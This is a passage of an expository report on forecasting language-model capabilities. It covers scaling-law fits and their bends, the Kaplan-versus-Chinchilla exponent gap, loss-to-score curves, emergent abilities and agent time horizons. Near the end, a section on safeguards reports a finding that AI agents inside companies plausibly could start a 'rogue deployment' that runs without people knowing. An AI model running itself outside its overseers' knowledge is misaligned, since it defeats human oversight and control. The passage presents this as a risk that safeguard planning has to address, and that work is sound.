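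Some gains were large. For one image network on ImageNet, the new formula's typical error was 0.7 per cent, against about 13 per cent for a power law with a floor. The gains were much smaller for the loss of language models, which ordinary scaling laws already describe well. Of five language models, the largest saw its error fall from 0.17 to 0.10 per cent, and two were better predicted by a simpler formula. The extra flexibility sometimes made predictions worse. On one task with a small collection of object photographs, the new formula's error was 21 per cent, against 13 per cent for a plain power law.

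In most of these tests, the data used for fitting already included the region around a break. The tests therefore show that the formula can continue a curve after a break has begun, which is easier than predicting a break in advance. Caballero and colleagues examined the harder problem with a small network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance started to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged each data point over more than 1,000 seeds, they could predict the later results only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. They then removed the noise by generating artificial data from the fitted formula, but the fit still had to include training sets of at least 415 examples, about where the break lies.

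In the example with a break at x = 4, the bend raises the loss at x = 6 by about 0.065, whether it is fairly sharp (f = 0.2) or very gradual (f = 1), but it has little effect on the largest pilot run. The sharper bend changes that run's loss by about 0.00000005. The gradual one raises it by 0.0024, which is slightly less than the smallest standard deviation between seeds reported earlier, 0.0027.

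Including breaks in the formula does not solve this problem. Each break adds three parameters, and four pilot runs are barely enough to determine the three parameters of the ordinary law. Caballero and colleagues also acknowledge that, with enough segments, their formula can fit any smooth curve. A forecaster who uses it still has to assume that no further break lies between the last pilot run and the target.

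There are general reasons to expect the fitted curve to bend somewhere. Zhao and Ren describe the power law, with its single exponent, as only the middle part of a longer curve. That curve begins with a plateau, because models with very little data do no better than a best guess, and ends with another plateau at the floor.

### Kaplan and Hoffmann on the best model size

Bends can also come from the way developers train and measure small models. The best-known case concerns how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both found that the best number of parameters grows as a power of compute, C^a, but disagreed about the exponent a. Kaplan's group first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates of its parameters). Hoffmann's group found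 about 0.50.

If the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the best model 155 times larger. With an exponent of 0.50, it becomes 32 times larger. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so the training text should grow 6.5 times in the first case and 32 times in the second. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, the adjusted formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a model of about 820 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. By then, the law from Kaplan and colleagues had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

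In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found out why the two laws differ. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters, starting with settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and then changing the settings one at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. The last column is calculated from the exponent.

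| Settings | Exponent a | Growth of best model size for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 320 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 131 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 64 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.571 | 52 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 31 |

The fit in the first row accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation, and its 95 per cent interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85. The interval measured only how precisely the runs determined the exponent under those settings, so it could not show that better settings would lower the exponent to 0.5.

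The first correction is to count a language model's last layer, which turns its internal signals into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the model's size and its compute. This omits about 10 per cent of the largest models in the experiment but about 90 per cent of the smallest, so model size seems to grow faster than it does. Suppose the best model size really rises 180-fold while compute rises 32,400-fold, which is an exponent of 0.5. Counting nine tenths of the largest model but only one tenth of the smallest multiplies both increases by nine. If the same models remained the best ones, the exponent would appear to be 0.59.

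The second correction concerns warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every model, about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 900 million parameters trains on 18 billion tokens, so warm-up takes up about 9 per cent of its training. At the same ratio, a model with 5 million parameters should train on 100 million tokens and would stop long before warm-up ended. The smallest models therefore did best with far more text than they would otherwise have needed. This made the best model size look too small at low compute and seem to grow too steeply as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

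The remaining gap came mostly from the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. Training on 100 million tokens with the original batch size of about 524,000 tokens allows only about 190 updates. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on models with up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the results, and used them to choose the settings for larger models.

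Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that matching it changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. Their final settings had no decay and still reproduced the exponent of 0.5.

Pearce and Song (2024), whose independent work Porian and colleagues describe, also identified the uncounted last layer as a cause. They reanalysed the Chinchilla losses recovered for the replication described earlier and trained models with up to 5 million parameters. They also found that the learning rate needed tuning, but that learning rate decay was not needed to get an exponent of 0.5. They did not identify the warm-up problem, and their reproduction of the earlier law gave an exponent near 0.73, not 0.88.

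Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 but hardly changed it for the largest. If the smallest pilot runs do badly because of such settings, the fitted curve is too steep and may predict too low a loss for a large model. By contrast, learning-rate decay helped more as compute increased, so a developer who tested it only on small models would underestimate its value.

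The loss curve from the first experiment almost coincided with the one from the last, because two errors in the original setup largely cancelled. The poor settings raised the losses at small scale, while leaving out the last layer made the compute look smaller than it was. A developer could therefore have forecast the loss quite well from a law that gave the wrong model size.

Once the optimiser was tuned, a power law with a floor fitted the losses and extrapolated well. The loss of a 901-million-parameter model, trained with about three times the largest compute budget used in the fit, matched the predicted trend. In the other experiments, the same kind of curve extrapolated poorly. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-chosen settings. If so, some bends in the data are a reason to retune the small models before trying a more flexible formula.

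The exponent may also depend on the training text. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, but Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the text more than once, because the collection is small.

### New recipes between model generations

A scaling law describes one recipe. Developers improve their data, network designs and training methods from one generation of models to the next, so a law fitted to last year's models may not describe this year's. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat a better recipe as extra compute. If it makes each operation m times as effective, the law becomes

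L = E + A · (m · C)^(−α)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates m from test results. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the researchers built a statistical model that places many tests and AI models on one scale of difficulty and capability. They then compared the models' positions with their training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, each year developers needed about six times less compute to reach the same capability.

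Sixfold progress a year for two years makes m equal to 36. With an exponent of 0.1, this lowers the excess loss by 30 per cent. On the low-floor curve at x = 6, the loss would be 1.876 instead of 1.951, again far outside the interval calculated from the pilot runs. This is only an illustration, because the sixfold estimate is based on capability, not loss.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3× per year for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025. It measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, and includes improvements made after the initial training. A comment on the post objects that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute inefficiently,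 so later models could easily match them with much less.

A single multiplier also assumes that a new recipe helps small and large models equally. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested different combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year, which is much less than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

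Patel and Han doubt that their results hold for the largest models. They argue that improvements in model design mainly made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and that a small experiment barely captures this benefit. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mixed material. Strict selection leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times.

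If the benefit of a recipe grows with scale, the exponent changes as well as the amplitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, giving them an advantage of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the advantage grew steadily between these points, an exponent of 0.1 would become about 0.111. Pilot runs at the lower scale would show almost no advantage. A real example is the transformer, whose advantage over an older design, the LSTM, increases with scale according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

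Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions, comes after the initial training on text. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the usual loss does not depend on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

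### A change in OpenAI's loss trend

The losses of successive OpenAI models after their initial training show a sharp change of trend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the old trend predicts a fall of 0.017, compared with 0.117 under the new one.

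The trend is plotted against release dates, and compute and recipes both changed over the period, so this change does not show that the relation between compute and loss has a bend. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions two possible problems with the data: the held-out dataset is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. He nevertheless doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

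Measures of capability have accelerated at other times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. He suggests that each company's progress sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a forecaster would have needed to know each company's training plans to predict the change, since the earlier scores contained no sign of it.

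### Forecasts based on compute alone

A curve that relates capability to compute across several generations of models overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gains came from better training recipes. Suppose the compute used for leading models has grown fourfold a year, and better recipes have had the same effect as a further sixfold increase each year. The models have then improved as if compute had grown 24-fold a year with a fixed recipe. For a new run with ten times the compute and an unchanged recipe, the curve predicts a gain equal to about 1.7 years of past progress, but the actual gain would equal only about 0.7 years.

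A forecaster makes the opposite error by fitting a curve to one recipe and applying it to models built with later ones. The forecast is then too pessimistic, as in the example with two years of sixfold progress. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by his colleague Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed more, so a forecast based on their estimates would use too high a compute figure as well as the wrong curve.

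Compute and recipes improved together, so past data can't easily separate their effects, as with the two almost equal inputs discussed earlier. Separating them becomes important when compute and recipes stop improving at their usual rates.

Researchers disagree about what would happen if growth in compute slowed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use both compute and algorithmic progress to forecast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much.

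## Predicting a large model's task performance

A loss forecast estimates only how well a large model will predict text. The people who pay for the model, or who have to make it safe, usually want to know what tasks it will be able to do, such as passing an exam or repairing a program. Forecasters usually predict task performance in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the large model's loss, then convert that loss into a test score with a curve fitted to the losses and scores of smaller models. The second step can turn a small error in the predicted loss into a large error in the predicted score.

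### From loss to test score

The second curve is usually S-shaped, because weak models score no better than guessing and very strong ones get almost everything right. On a test where guessing earns nothing, a simple version is the logistic curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20 · (L − L₀)))

L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the score is 50 per cent, and 20 is the steepness per unit of loss. If L₀ and the forecast loss are both 1.95, the predicted score is 50 per cent. If the actual loss is 0.06 lower than forecast, the exponent is −1.2 and the score is about 77 per cent, while a loss 0.06 higher gives a score of about 23 per cent. An error of this size is realistic, since the low-floor and high-floor curves described earlier differed by 0.062 at 1,000 times the largest pilot run's compute.

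The same error has little effect on the predicted score where the curve is flat. At a loss of 2.25 the predicted score is 0.2 per cent, and lowering the loss by 0.06 raises it only to 0.8 per cent. Where the curve is steepest, each 0.01 change in loss changes the predicted score by about 5 percentage points.

The second curve is also an extrapolation, so the score forecast can be wrong even if the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose the largest pilot run has a loss of 2.20. The run would score 0.7 per cent if L₀ is 1.95 and 0.2 per cent if L₀ is 1.89, a difference of about five correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions. At the target loss of 1.95, these two values of L₀ give scores of 50 and 23 per cent.

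Together, the two steps assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues report that this is broadly true of models after their initial training, even for abilities that are hard to know in advance. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Further training weakens the link between loss and ability even more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes recent findings that it creates large differences between models trained with similar compute, and GPT-4o and o3, discussed earlier, are an extreme case. The assumption is therefore safest for models that share a recipe and have had only their initial training.

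### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Gadre and colleagues published one of the more optimistic studies in 2024. They trained language models on several collections of text and found that the average error over 17 tasks followed the loss closely enough to predict. For a single task, the corresponding law is

score = a · e^(c · L) + b

so the score forms a straight line when plotted against e^(c · L).

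Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined Gadre and colleagues' results on 46 tasks, one task at a time. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly along such a line. On the other 28, the score got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a line, or showed no trend.

The two findings are compatible, because an average over many tasks can be smooth even when the results on individual tasks are not. An average is useful for comparing two training methods but much less useful for assessing one particular ability.

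Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers those models' loss on code without helping much with conversation. There is no agreed rule for choosing the text, so a forecaster could reach either conclusion.

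The trend can also depend on details of the test. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss of both sets of models on C4, and three of the ten tasks had clearly different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

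The 39 per cent figure depends on these tasks, these models and one type of curve, so it is not a general rate. An S-shaped curve might fit some of the sudden jumps, but a forecaster who had seen only the flat part would still not know where the curve rises. More flexible methods may also do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracies so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for logistic scaling laws. However, as with bends in loss curves, the forecast is easier once accuracy has begun to rise.

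### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two-step method on individual tasks. They predicted the performance of two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion. They based the predictions on a "ladder" of 16 small models, made by training each of four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four different amounts of text. Training the ladder used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two targets.

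They used a task loss, the model's loss on the correct answer to each question, instead of the general loss. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the final task losses of the 16 models. For the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 pairs of task loss and accuracy. They got these pairs by also testing the small models at many points during training.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model in per cent. The last two columns show each step's error separately, relative to the actual value. The last column gives the error the second step would have made if the task loss had been known exactly.

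| Test | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in task loss | Error of second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
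| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

On the first four tests, the forecasts for both targets were within about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and the forecast for the larger model on ARC-Challenge was 11.1 points too low.

The errors of the two steps can add up or cancel. On ARC-Challenge, the first step predicted too high a loss, and the second gave too low an accuracy even for the correct loss, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy. On Social IQa, the errors had opposite signs and mostly cancelled, so the forecast was close partly by luck. On CommonsenseQA, an error of nearly 12 per cent in the task loss produced an error of only 3 points in accuracy.

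To find a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much one small model's task loss fluctuated near the end of its training. Across ten tests, including two left out of the main experiment, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Across the other nine tests, the correlation falls to about 0.3. A large fluctuation is a reasonable warning sign, but a forecast can still be poor when the fluctuation is small.

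The choice of loss also mattered. Replacing the task loss with the general loss on C4 reduced the relative error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9 to 1.4 per cent for the smaller target, and from 17.5 to 3.9 per cent for the larger one. On MMLU, the same change raised the larger target's error from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer could tell which loss suited each test only from the targets' actual scores, which are not available when making the forecast.

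Using less compute for the ladder also made the prediction less accurate. For the smaller target, the error on MMLU was 1.3 per cent with the full ladder and about 12 per cent with small models that used only 0.1 per cent of the target's compute.

### Predicting reasoning from one small model

Performance on mathematics and programming tasks is harder to predict because small models can barely do them. A model with 1 billion parameters may solve so few problems that its score is mostly noise. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, one such model's scores tended to fall as it trained on more text, while larger models trained on the same text improved.

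Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measure the small model's loss on a solution written by a much stronger model, instead of having the small model solve the problem itself. They give more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability, which is meant to reduce the influence of formatting and phrasing. The probability that the small model assigns to a correct solution can rise long before the model can produce one.

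Researchers used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming. The average errors were 1.4 and 1.5 points. Predicting from the small model's own test scores gave errors of 3.7 and 19.8 points.

These figures overstate how well a developer could predict a large model's performance before training it. Each data point paired a small and a large model trained on the same amount of text, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. The researchers fitted a curve to four fifths of the points and tested it on the rest, so the fit already used the large model's scores at other amounts of text. Most of the test points lay between points used for the fit.

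A second experiment was closer to a real forecast. Koh and colleagues fitted the relation between a small model and a 7-billion-parameter model on one collection of text, then used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. On four of five tests the error was between 0.04 and 1.4 points. On CommonsenseQA the predicted score was 54.3 per cent and the actual score was 44.6 per cent.

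Some of the errors are small because the scores were low; the larger model solved only 3.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems. Assuming that the second collection would give the same scores as the first would have produced an average error of 5.0 points, against 2.5 for the method. The method was therefore more accurate on average, although the simple assumption would have been closer on one test, MMLU Pro.

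Ranking training collections is easier than predicting a large model's exact score. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters, scored in the same way, correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1.2-billion-parameter model for about 81 per cent of pairs. This may be enough for a developer choosing between collections, but a correct ranking does not show whether the large model will reach a given level of ability.

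### Sudden gains in ability

On some tests, models score close to chance up to a certain size and then improve sharply. Wei and colleagues described many such cases in 2022 and called them emergent abilities. If these abilities really appear at a particular scale, pilot runs below that scale contain no sign of them. Researchers have given three explanations for the sharp improvement, which lead to different advice for forecasters.

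Wei and colleagues explain the change by proposing that a model must reach a certain size to learn some skills. If they are right, the change is real, and a forecaster has to know where the threshold lies.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in task performance come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, the test gives credit only if all of them are right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time then scores about 1 per cent. At 90 per cent per token it scores 12 per cent, at 95 per cent it scores 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 82 per cent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster could avoid the surprise by tracking the probability of each correct token. The scoring rule explains some sudden gains, which is one reason task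 losses and written solutions are useful for forecasting. But Lourie and colleagues note in their review that changing the measure reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Near a threshold, the random seed can determine whether a model of a given size learns a skill. Most studies train one model at each size, so a jump may only mean that the smaller model failed to learn the skill and the next one succeeded.

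Suppose a training run scores 80 per cent if the model learns a skill and 5 per cent if it does not. At four increasing model sizes, the share of runs that learn the skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. The average score rises steadily, from 12.5 to 27.5, 50 and 72.5 per cent. But the most common score jumps from 5 to 80 per cent between the second and third sizes, and a forecaster with one run at each size would probably see a jump somewhere.

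Zhao and colleagues trained small models with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested out-of-distribution generalisation on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, even where the most common score jumped.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also supports part of the first view. Single-layer models never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers. But this real threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run at each size would have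 overestimated it.

They then tested language models. To use less compute than training from scratch, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, their scores split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around that level or better. The larger model's scores did not split at 10 per cent. The models' loss on the answers also formed two groups.

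This is good evidence that seeds can produce apparent jumps, but weaker evidence about how often they do so in the largest models. The networks were small, the damage to the language models was artificial, and the two groups differed mostly in their skill with the answer format. Still, the result resembles the all-or-nothing outcomes of the models that learned to form questions, described earlier. Where such splits occur, a forecaster has to predict both the probability that a run will succeed and the score it will reach if it does. Estimating that probability takes several runs at each size, which is practical for pilot models but not for the target model.

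### Forecasts of what AI agents can do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Forecasts of an agent's performance have another source of uncertainty, because its score also depends on the software and instructions around the model.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the scores of leading models. Some predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

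| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Shared factor in test scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The Elo rating comes from users who compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The shared factor is a single number that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. With either measure, release date was a better predictor than compute, probably because it also reflects improvements in training recipes. These errors come from only 38 models and from test periods that were sometimes as short as two months, so the results do not show how accurate the methods are a year ahead.

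In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, they forecast 54 per cent for a simple agent and 87 per cent for the best one. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they forecast 55 and 66 per cent. At the time, their own simple agent repaired about 33 per cent of the SWE-bench faults with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public agent using the same model repaired 62 per cent. A forecast that does not specify the agent's setup can therefore be wrong by nearly 30 points even if it is right about the model.

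A more aggressive forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in 2025, predicted a score of 85 per cent by the end of August that year. According to a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the best score had risen from about 64 per cent when the scenario was published to 75 per cent.

### Forecasts of task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Human experts time most of the tasks by completing them. For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon is not a sharp limit. GPT-5's was about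 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 1.5 and 3 hours and always failed another third.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which invites extrapolation. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written seven weeks later, she compares this with what different past trends would have implied:

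| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

All three start from 5 hours and assume exponential growth, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the choice of period. By February METR had already measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the collection had few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra then raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

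METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the January forecast was too low, the revised guess looks too high, and the trends from 2024 and 2025 came closest. This comparison is rough because the year was not over, newer models had already appeared, and METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

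Changing the tasks can change the estimated trend as well as the latest measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimates for two older models dropped by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 at the first rate and 6.9 at the second. Both rates are within the original margin of error. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' results instead of timing people, found a doubling time of about six months, or a factor of 4 per year.

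Equal steps on this scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took 2 minutes, but outside this range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth from 3 to 30 minutes is weak evidence about how fast models will progress on longer tasks.

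Forecasters have revised their estimates in both directions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged in a reply to comments that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements from METR.

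METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that this is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If it is right, a trend fitted to the earlier period would have produced forecasts that were too low.

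### From checkable tasks to judgement

Most of these forecasts concern tasks whose results a program can check. Applying them to other work means extrapolating to a different distribution of tasks as well as across scale or time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply when a program can check the answer, which may explain part of the gap between performance on checkable tasks and on other work.

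Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The same model can thus have very different time horizons on different kinds of work, so a forecast for one kind may be of little use for another.

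### Forecasts and safeguards

Developers need time to prepare safeguards such as stronger security, monitoring of the model's actions and limits on who may use it. Waiting for the finished model's test results may leave too little time, because companies often use new models internally before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A time-horizon evaluation also usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its January collection of tasks.

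Suppose a developer plans to introduce stronger security for any model that it expects to score at least 50 per cent on a test of hacking. A forecast of 30 per cent would not trigger the plan. But if the actual loss is 0.06 lower than predicted, the model scores 59 per cent on the logistic curve above and lacks the planned protection. An error in the other direction would cost money and perhaps delay a harmless model. The first error is worse when the ability is dangerous, which is a reason to act on the higher scores that are still plausible instead of the central forecast.

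Such a rule works only if the range is narrow enough to guide a decision. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. Their 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

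## Prediction intervals and the choice of small training runs

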